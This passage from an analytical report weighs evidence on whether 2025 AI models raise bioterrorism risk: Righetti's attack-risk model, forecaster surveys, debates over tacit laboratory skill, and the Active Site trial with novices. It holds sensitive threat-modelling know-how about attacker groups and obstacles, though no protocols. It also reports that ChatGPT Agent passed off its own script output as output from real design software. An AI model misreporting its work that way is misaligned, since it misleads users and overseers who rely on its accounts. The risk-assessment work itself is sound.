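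The 1.5% is therefore the median expert's forecast of the risk under a condition that o3 then met, and it is a poor estimate of the risk that o3 actually created. The Institute planned to survey the same experts again. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe its later survey of a 77-person panel in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was still 0.3% for a slightly broader event, although o3 had met the condition months earlier. That panel may have differed from the first, or its members may not have had the VCT result in mind, but their answer does not support the claim that the risk had already risen fivefold.

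To the extent that one trusts a forecast based on a test score, the survey supports critics who thought the companies acted too late, because OpenAI had classified o3 as below High.

### A model of attacks by individuals

Righetti estimated the chance of an attack by breaking it into stages instead of asking people for a single number. His model covers a narrower danger, in which one to five people, not directed by a terrorist organisation or a state, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Because he leaves out governments, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, he treats the result as more of a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

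The model multiplies six inputs:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money to try. L is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. O is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of people the epidemic would kill.

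Righetti estimated A, L, O and R separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and for everyone else. The table shows his central values. A number after an arrow applies if AI passes the thresholds described below.

| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
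| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| O: could overcome other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He labels the O figures in his summary tables as the share of people who would be stopped, but his totals make sense only if those figures are the share who would succeed.

The evidence for these inputs varies a lot in quality. For A, he had good American data on degrees and wealth, which he extrapolated to the rest of the world. For L, he found no public experiment on how well non-experts perform in a laboratory, so he combined earlier expert estimates, answers from the Institute's survey and error rates in other technical work. One earlier panel of 12 experts had put novices' chances of success at 0–5% and highly skilled people's at 55–75%.

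Righetti also estimated that, of attackers prepared to spend a month on an attack, about a third would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. In the survey's answers, 63% of the successes among STEM graduates came from people who worked for at least a year. A model that helped only the most patient attackers would therefore reach few people, and to raise the overall rate much it would have to help those who give up after three to six months. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold allows up to one year, so it also covers people who would add little to Righetti's total because they are so rare.

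R has the weakest support. Righetti relied on a database that lists about two STEM graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could. He also assumed that attempts by people worldwide might be about as frequent as Americans' publicly known attempts to assassinate their president, roughly 0.1 per million people a year. Survey participants had given much higher figures, but he found some of these unreasonable and thought the participants might have misread the question. His range for STEM graduates runs from a tenth of his central value to ten times it.

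For E, he multiplied a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick a suitable one and an 80% chance that it would then spread. He rounded the result, 16%, to 20%. He withheld most of his reasoning as sensitive. For D, he used the history of natural epidemics to estimate about 2.5 million deaths.

### Multiplying the inputs

For STEM graduates, 1% of 20 million is 200,000 people, and 26% of those is 52,000. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there are about 0.0016 capable attempts a year. Adding the equivalent figures for the other groups gives about 0.0077 attempts a year, or one every 130 years. Multiplying this by a 20% chance of escalation gives an annual epidemic risk of 0.15%, the same as Righetti's published result.

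He then assumed that trials had shown AI passing two thresholds. In the laboratory trial, AI would raise the share of STEM graduates who made an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the planning trial, judges would give attack plans written by graduates with AI a score of 7 out of 9. The scoring rubric came from a 2023 experiment in which teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

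| Result | Without this AI | With both thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The figures in brackets are 90% ranges, which Righetti obtained by running the calculation 100,000 times with different values for the inputs. The overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI might make no difference, because both columns depend on the same uncertain inputs. If the true risk is near the bottom of one range, it is probably near the bottom of the other too.

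About a third of the sevenfold rise in risk comes from the higher laboratory success of STEM graduates. With the central inputs, raising their success rate from 1% to 11% and changing nothing else increases the annual risk to about 0.47%. The rest of the rise comes from Righetti's assumptions about indirect effects: that people without doctorates become twice as willing to try, that biologists become twice as likely to succeed, and that 1% of everyone else could make the virus. These assumptions are reasonable, but a laboratory trial with STEM graduates would not test any of them.

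The planning threshold has no separate effect on the result because Righetti kept O the same. He expected AI to help people plan but also to allow less able people to get as far as needing a plan, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. This matters for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic's uplift trial measured planning. If AI improved only planning, nothing would offset the gain, so both O and the risk in Righetti's model would rise. His estimates are for AI that passes both thresholds, so they do not show how much risk better plans alone would add.

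In the model, AI also changes who the likely attackers are. By the same arithmetic, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, despite their small numbers, but about a fifth once AI passes the thresholds. STEM graduates' share rises from a fifth to about three fifths. This supports the companies' decision to base the official threshold on help to novices, although it does not show that the AI models of 2025 could help novices that much.

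Righetti attributes the wide range in the baseline mainly to uncertainty about how many biologists would try and to the small chance of an enormous epidemic. He found that some inputs matter far more in combination. Estimated deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only STEM graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their rate of willingness to one per million. They exceeded 100,000 when he made both changes.

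Righetti calls the results expected deaths, but they are the medians of his simulations. An expected value is normally the mean, which is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention. The mean is higher here because a few simulations produce very large death tolls. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as products of several quantities often do, the published ranges imply means about four times the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it.

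He also considered a more dangerous case in which AI or other tools help discover new viruses as well. The annual risk rises only to 1.3%, but deaths rise to 52,000 because the epidemics are worse. That ability is closer to the companies' next thresholds, CBRN-4 and Critical.

### How much support the two estimates give each other

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimate of annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. On some inputs, reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Their medians were similar to Righetti's, but this is only modest support for his estimates because they had read a draft with his numbers and reasoning before giving their own. One of the experts was also a managing director at Deloitte, which had graded Anthropic's planning trial.

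In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the risk rose nearly eightfold under the combined assumption about influenza, attack plans and DNA, compared with sevenfold in Righetti's model. But the Institute lists Righetti as an author of the survey, and he used its answers to estimate laboratory success, so the agreement between the two projects should not count as independent confirmation.

Righetti's baseline and the survey's are not directly comparable. Righetti's 0.15% is for epidemics that individuals or tiny groups cause on purpose and that kill more than 10,000 people. The survey's 0.3% is for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and it is not limited to such attackers.

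### Can an outsider rebuild the companies' thresholds?

Public estimates are enough to construct a threshold, but not to work out the one that either company used. Anthropic has not published its risk model. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in May 2025 that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", referring to someone trying to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu. His statement did not include a probability.

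Anthropic judged its planning trial against two uplift ratios, 2.8 for acceptable risk and 5 for significant risk, which it had first tied to a hypothetical real-world trial. Let B be the number of deaths a year that people with basic training would be expected to cause without AI, and suppose that deaths rise in proportion to their success. An uplift ratio of r then adds (r − 1) × B deaths a year, so the lower mark allows 1.8 × B extra deaths and the upper mark corresponds to 4 × B. If B is 10, Anthropic would accept up to 18 more deaths a year, and if B is 1,000, up to 1,800. Without knowing B, an outsider cannot tell how cautious the marks are.

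Multiplying Righetti's central inputs for STEM graduates gives one possible value of B, about 780 deaths a year before any AI safeguards. The lower mark would then allow about 1,400 extra deaths a year, and the upper mark would mean about 3,100. But across his range for how many STEM graduates would try, the lower mark could allow anywhere from 140 to 14,000 extra deaths a year, a far wider spread than the difference between the two marks.

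Righetti's own thresholds do not match Anthropic's marks either, and they show how much the meaning of an uplift ratio depends on the task. His laboratory threshold, a rise from 1% to 11%, is a ratio of 11, more than twice Anthropic's upper mark. His planning threshold, a rise from 3.5 to 7 points, is a ratio of 2, below the 2.53 that Anthropic measured for Opus 4. Opus 4 may still not have crossed this threshold, because the trials used different rubrics and the 2023 participants worked in teams.

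OpenAI published even less in 2025, giving neither an uplift ratio nor a risk estimate for High. In a 2024 article that Righetti cites, it had acknowledged that turning test results into a calibrated risk threshold was difficult. Righetti argues that passing his first two thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since AI would add 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. The deaths clearly number in the thousands, but their dollar value falls short of the "hundreds of billions" in the definition.

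Righetti's argument assumes that OpenAI's definition refers to average deaths per year, after allowing for how unlikely an attack is. The framework does not say so, and it may mean the damage from a successful attack. If an outsider accepts Righetti's reading and sets the limit at 1,000 extra deaths a year, his central inputs imply that a model would cross the threshold by raising STEM graduates' rate of laboratory success from 1% to about 2.3%. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 did not include a laboratory trial with novices, so nobody could compare either model with that figure.

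## Arguments over hands-on skill, materials and laboratory access

In Righetti's model, the risk depends heavily on how many people could make a virus in a laboratory and then overcome the obstacles outside it. Sceptics about the 2025 classifications believe that these steps stop nearly everyone and that better instructions make little difference. An older forum post, *Propaganda or Science*, sums up their case by arguing that a language model adds danger only under two conditions: people could not easily find the same information elsewhere, and a lack of information is what holds attackers back. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests mostly address the first condition.

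### The Peppin review

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) for an academic conference held a month after Anthropic released Opus 4. The paper reviews the public evidence on language models that help people gather information and plan an attack, and on specialised AI tools that help scientists design harmful agents. The companies' thresholds for novices mainly concern language models. On these, it covers four studies: a 2023 exercise with students by Soice and colleagues, an experiment by RAND, and tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on their own models.

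| Study | Participants | Compared with internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9–12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 (Claude 3) | Not published | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

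Peppin and colleagues concluded that research on the subject was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in method or transparency. They also concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. The table supports the first conclusion much better than the second, because weak studies cannot show that a risk is absent. A trial that splits 100 people evenly into two groups will miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about 30% of the time. With 45 people, it will miss that difference about 60% of the time. RAND scored plans by team, so it had even fewer results to compare.

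The evidence was also old, since Claude 3, the newest model named in the table, came out more than a year before Opus 4. Peppin and colleagues mention newer models and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but they treat help with laboratory troubleshooting, the kind of help that most worried SecureBio, as a separate danger that few people had studied.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in August 2025, raises the age of the review's evidence as a main objection. The review relied on company findings from 2024, and both companies had since raised their assessments. CSIS adds that a serious security policy cannot consider only the kinds of attack that have already happened.

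CSIS is right about the dates, but its argument is partly circular as a defence of the classifications, because the companies' later warnings are the judgements in dispute. CSIS also overstates those warnings. It writes that both companies now flagged "substantial and immediate biorisks", when Anthropic had said that it could not rule out having reached its threshold and OpenAI that it expected to reach its own soon. The CSIS report has more useful evidence in an Anthropic employee's score of 91% in the planning trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That was above Anthropic's 80% mark, but the mark applied to the group's average, which fell short. The score may mean that someone who knows a model well can get much more out of it than a typical participant, though this employee may simply have known more biology.

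Peppin and colleagues did not ask companies to stop worrying, and wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. They wanted researchers to:

- study the whole chain from intention to release, including skills, materials and facilities;
- pay more attention to models built or tuned for biology than to general-purpose ones;
- run trials with clear controls and realistic conditions before governments require tests of doubtful validity.

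Some of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models and would have to run any tests that governments required. Their argument therefore needs careful checking, but their request for whole-chain evidence is sound.

### Information already online

In January 2024, a US commission on biotechnology and national security said that language models offered no information "beyond what is already available on the internet". Peppin and colleagues quote this to support their own conclusion. Anthropic replies that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. Jasper Götting of SecureBio makes a similar point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that someone can type a question into a model and get a full answer, while someone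 who has to search for scattered pieces of information will probably fail.

The companies tested this argument better than the sceptics' other arguments. Everyone in Anthropic's planning trial had the internet, but people who also had Opus 4 scored far higher, so for writing a plan the model was clearly more than a faster search engine. Novices benefited little from the model in OpenAI's quiz, but OpenAI had left its safeguards on.

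Neither result shows that better plans lead to more successful attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to establish whether knowledge is the real barrier. Cybersecurity researchers, by contrast, can study a huge number of successful and failed attacks. Governments and companies also keep key findings about attackers' technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

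### Skill learned by doing

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery because people learn it from a mentor and through many small failures. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move a measured amount of liquid correctly from one container to another. Biological materials are fragile, and contamination can ruin weeks of work without the beginner knowing why. A reader with laboratory experience replied that this was somewhat exaggerated, since most of the work needs only basic coordination and checks that first-year students learn.

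The sceptics' best historical evidence is that trained people have failed. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce an anthrax weapon designed in Russia, even though it had received detailed protocols and samples. Scientists from the original facility had to work beside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some skills are unconscious, so people cannot write them down, and that some belong to a team and are lost when it breaks up.

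This case shows that even professionals can need more than a protocol. But the plant was manufacturing a weapon for a state, while the companies' thresholds concern individuals and small groups, who might need far less of a contagious agent. Unlike a protocol, a model can also answer questions. It is unclear how much of the visiting scientists' help was demonstration rather than advice they could have given in a letter.

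Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that most of the important knowledge can be put into words. They say that safety assessments create a false sense of security by assuming that would-be attackers need tacit knowledge. They break technical success down into smaller abilities, such as obtaining materials, choosing between alternatives and recovering from mistakes, and ask whether a model could explain each one.

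Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post on their paper, explains that Breivik had no real scientific training, learned from online sources and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry considerably more complex than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from commercially made DNA.

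If Brent and McKelvey are right, the companies acted too late, because these models came out before Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. But Breivik is a weak example of uplift from AI. He succeeded using the internet, so to the extent his case shows that a determined novice can learn alone, it suggests that a model would add less. He is also a single success chosen after the event, and we don't know how many people tried something similar and gave up. Brent and McKelvey also assessed the models' answers only as text, and the sceptics doubt that a novice could follow those answers in a laboratory.

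Part of the disagreement is over what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means only what nobody can articulate, then any tip a model can explain was never tacit, and the barrier shrinks by definition. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that better tools could record, because personal and shared skill would remain. Götting suggests that models do so well on questions virologists consider tacit because people may use the word for facts they need years of experience to hold in mind together, which a model can do. That would explain the VCT scores, but manual skill would still be a barrier.

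Ho and Berg also separate physical skill from other tacit knowledge. They think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill, since virologists discussing these risks do not seem to rank it well above other obstacles. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot slightly supports this view. Its eight participants did surprisingly well at basic procedures with or without Claude, which suggests that simple bench work is easier than its reputation implies. The pilot provides little evidence about harder work, and in a later trial with 153 novices, only 5–7% of either group completed the core tasks.

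Both sides also cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop in the 1990s and harmed nobody. Olvera argues that the cult failed because it lacked expertise, even though it had money and scientists. CSIS stresses how many steps the group completed with fewer than two dozen technical members. By Olvera's own account, though, several of the cult's mistakes were errors of judgement that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught in conversation. The case is therefore poor evidence that verbal advice could not have helped.

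A laboratory experiment could separate manual skill from advice by giving one group of novices an expert who answers only by text and images, and another group an expert who stands beside them. If only the second group succeeded, the first group would have lacked a skill that no chatbot could supply. If both groups succeeded, the barrier would be knowledge. Neither company reported such a comparison in 2025, and their written tests could not replace it. VCT and OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions measure only the part of experience that people can put into words, so a novice advised by a model with perfect scores on both could still ruin every sample.

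OpenAI had itself relied on this barrier. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an earlier version of the review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, quotes OpenAI's assessment that its o1 models could not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". By July 2025 OpenAI no longer considered the need for these skills enough reason to keep ChatGPT Agent below High. In the meantime it had published better test scores, but no laboratory evidence that models had begun to replace those skills.

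### Laboratories and materials

A skilled person also needs a laboratory. Ho and Berg quote virologists who describe suitable laboratories as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. For the most dangerous pathogens, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* lists facility certification, security clearances and specialised training as further requirements that researchers must complete before they can start to acquire the practical skills.

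Ho and Berg report two replies. One is that many people already have access to such facilities, legally or not, and the other is that an attacker might not need them. The first matters more for the thresholds. The estimate of 30,000 leaves out people who have access to a laboratory but lack the particular skills, such as students and technicians in neighbouring fields. A model that supplied the missing knowledge could help these people most, and many of them would count as having a "basic technical background" under the companies' definitions.

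Material barriers have also been falling for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic points to cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised kits and easily available equipment. CSIS traces the decline over several decades, from an American wartime programme with about 4,500 staff to two Canadian scientists who re-created an extinct horse virus in 2017 for about $100,000. But the wartime programme was developing weapons for an army, while the Canadians had scientific training and made their virus for medical research. The comparison shows that materials have become cheaper, but not that novices can now do the work.

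An obstacle that AI leaves unchanged lowers the total risk but not the uplift ratio. Righetti assumes that 26% of STEM graduates who could make a virus would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory. Under his central inputs, if AI raised their laboratory success from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, there would be one more capable attempt about every 64 years. If only 2.6% got past those obstacles, there would be one more about every 640 years. In both cases the uplift ratio is 11, because AI multiplies the number of capable graduates by that amount. Strong material barriers are therefore a better reason to doubt that a model crossed a threshold based on expected deaths than one based on how much the model helps.

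Authorised test purchases and audits of suppliers would show how hard materials are to get and whether safeguards outside AI are working. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that American rules on screening DNA orders do not bind the whole private market. The companies' tests covered little of this. Anthropic's planning trial may have included questions of access, but planning to obtain equipment is much easier than obtaining it. Anthropic's DNA design test covered supplier screening only on a computer. A laboratory trial tests hands-on work but not access, because its organisers provide the room, equipment and materials.

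### The need for repeated testing

Biologists rarely get a complicated procedure right the first time. Ho and Berg quote the researcher Norwood, who argues that AI might well help with design but that nobody can avoid repeated physical testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends the point to the stages after the first laboratory success. A biological agent must still be made into a weapon, each stage requires different skills, and both the American and Soviet programmes had agents fail partway through.

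This argument is strongest against fears of new pathogens, because nobody knows in advance whether a new design will work. It is weaker for known agents, which the companies' thresholds for novices address, though a group would still have to make a known procedure work with its own equipment.

Repetition can also increase the value of advice. If a group can make ten attempts at a step, and each has a 2% chance of success, it will succeed about 18% of the time. If better troubleshooting raised the chance per attempt to 6%, that figure would rise to about 46%. But ten attempts are no better than one if a beginner keeps making the same unnoticed error. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that non-experts cannot tell when a model's instructions contain critical mistakes.

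Researchers would have to follow people for months to find out which pattern is more common, recording how many attempts they needed and whether the model helped them recover from failures. Anthropic's participants had at most two days and OpenAI's took one-hour quizzes, and neither group had a physical result to learn from. SecureBio saw ChatGPT Agent pass off output from its own scripts as output from real design software, and an error like that could waste a beginner's next ten attempts.

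### Whether help to trained people matters more

Other critics think the thresholds concern the wrong people. They argue that trained users know what to ask and can spot bad answers, so they will benefit from a better model long before novices do. A company that waits for evidence of novice uplift would then get its warning late. In the first version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) likewise fault existing benchmarks for overlooking help to people who already have skills. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

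The companies' focus on novices partly reflects an old distinction between two kinds of AI model. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that specialists at first expected language models to "raise the floor" for novices and specialised biological models to "raise the ceiling" for experts. That distinction is breaking down, because AI agents that write code could help people modify or build the specialised models.

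The seven experts who assessed ChatGPT Agent also expected trained people to benefit most. It is less clear whether trained people account for more of the danger. Novices far outnumber them, so more novices will want to cause mass harm. Trained biologists are also numerous, with nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences awarded each year in the United States alone, yet they almost never attack. Batalis observes that people who have the skills do not necessarily want to use them.

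By a rough calculation from Righetti's central inputs, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise by about 0.12 percentage points if AI doubled the share of biologists with doctorates who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%. To add the same risk through STEM graduates, AI would have to raise their success rate from 1% to nearly 5%, assuming they became no more willing to try. Help to biologists could therefore matter more at first. But graduates' success rate could rise much further than biologists', which can increase at most fivefold, so these novices would account for most of the added risk if models became good enough. The doubling is also Righetti's assumption, and a specialist who could already make a known agent might save time with a model without becoming any more dangerous.

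A trial could measure this by having trained people do two matched laboratory tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Comparing each person's two results would control for differences in starting skill, such as those between a new postdoctoral researcher and a veteran virologist. OpenAI included 50 biologists with doctorates in its 2024 study of written tasks, but reported no similar trial for ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.

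If the critics are right, the relevant warning came before either classification, in OpenAI's February 2025 finding about help to experts.

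## Controlled trials with novices

An experiment can settle part of the argument over hands-on skill by comparing how far novices get in a real laboratory with and without a model. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do in biology, ran such an experiment between 26 June and 22 August 2025. It began five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and was under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February, too late for either company to use them in its decision.

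### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no language models, and the other 77 could use both. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

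About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. They were similar to the people described in both companies' thresholds, though slightly less trained than Anthropic's example of someone with an undergraduate science degree. The control group's tools were also fairly close to OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021, because Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines.

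The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. ChatGPT Agent is not on the published list of models. Participants switched freely between models, with OpenAI's accounting for about 42% of the text, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. The trial measured the benefit of having all these models together, not how much Opus 4 or GPT-5 would have helped alone.

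The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated monitors that block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the models also lacked their trained refusals, but refusals probably mattered little because the work was harmless. The trial was more informative in this respect than OpenAI's quiz for novices, which kept the safeguards on.

Three core tasks represented the main laboratory work in making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Participants also did a warm-up exercise measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as time allowed. The scientists who assessed the samples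 did not know which group had produced them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main comparison before the work began, which made it harder for anyone to choose a convenient measure afterwards.

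### Four successes against five

Four people in the model group and five in the control group completed all three core tasks. The table gives each uplift ratio with its 95% interval.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
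| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The main comparison used a one-sided test and gave P = 0.759. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the models would occur about three times in four.

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at that task (P = 0.025). The model group also finished it about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for comparing the groups on several tasks, so one result at this level could be due to chance.

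They also divided the tasks, apart from the warm-up, into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the figure as 16 of 17, and 17 is the number of steps in the core tasks.

The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead can carry through the rest of the task. The researchers' own model is a better guide. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further. That makes some benefit likely but doesn't show that access would have led to more finished viruses.

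### Comparing the result with Anthropic's marks

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated an uplift ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, including ones they had not tested (0.74 to 2.62).

These intervals exclude both of Anthropic's marks, 2.8 for acceptable risk and 5 for significant risk. The interval for the main comparison does too, but it ends at 2.62, only slightly below 2.8. Another common formula, which uses the logarithm of the ratio, gives an upper limit of about 2.83. If the counts had been reversed, with five successes in the model group and four in the control group, the researchers' method would have given an upper limit of about 4.2. The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence against a ratio of 5 than against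 2.8. The intervals for producing a virus and measuring RNA extend above 2.8, though neither reaches 5.

The estimate of 1.42 is for one task, and an attacker would have to complete several. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The researchers' estimate for the whole sequence is lower, probably because the models did not help people finish assembling DNA and because a few able people tended to succeed at everything. If success at each task had been independent, about one person in the control group would have completed all three, but five did.

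Active Site's trial was closer to the real-world trial behind Anthropic's marks than Anthropic's own plan-writing exercise was, but it still left out much of what an attacker would face. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The virus was also easier to make than influenza. On the other hand, the trial lasted eight weeks, much less than the year Anthropic's threshold allows, and participants might have benefited more from the models with more time.

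By Anthropic's criteria, then, mid-2025 models probably gave a typical novice an acceptably low level of help with bench work. The trial does not contradict the 2.53 ratio Anthropic measured for Opus 4, because that ratio was for help with planning.

In Righetti's risk model, the laboratory threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and technology graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. A gain of 10 points therefore looks unlikely even on the trial's easier tasks, although it lasted a month less than the model's three months.

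### What nine successes can show

With only nine successes in total, small chance differences could have changed the result. If two more people in the model group had finished and two fewer in the control group, the uplift ratio would have been about 2.0.

Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and they chose the size of the trial accordingly. Far fewer participants succeeded. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore cannot show that models make no difference.

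It does say more about some sizes of effect than others. Taking the nine successes as given, one can calculate how likely they were to split four to five under different true uplift ratios:

| True uplift ratio | Chance of a four-to-five split | How much better "no effect" explains the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 24% | – |
| 1.4 | 18% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 10% | 2.4 times |
| 2.8 | 4.5% | 5 times |
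| 5 | 0.7% | 33 times |

These figures are rough, but they show why "no significant uplift" is a poor summary of the trial. The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold effect and fairly good evidence against a 2.8-fold effect, but it barely distinguishes a 40% benefit from no benefit.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the model group and of the control group would complete the core tasks. Parry and colleagues report the median forecasts. The last column shows the median forecast for the model group divided by the median forecast for the control group.

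| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between these small groups are noisy, although the order stayed the same in more than three quarters of their checks.

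The virologists' mistake was mostly to overestimate novices. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with the internet alone, almost five times the actual share. They expected models to increase that share by only a third, which happens to match the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters better predicted how hard novices would find the work but expected models to double the success rate, so the virologists were not the most mistaken about AI.

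More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a laboratory, materials and eight weeks. This result supports the sceptics, who think that a lack of laboratory skill stops nearly every beginner. The virologists' answers fit that view less well, because these specialists did not expect a lack of skill to stop so many.

The institute also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

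That is a small change for a group that had expected models to more than double novices' success. But novices are only one source of risk, and this outbreak could also start with an accident in a professional laboratory. When respondents imagined a later trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the control group succeeded, their median estimate rose only to 0.7%. They evidently thought most of the risk did not depend on how much models help novices in the laboratory.

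### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

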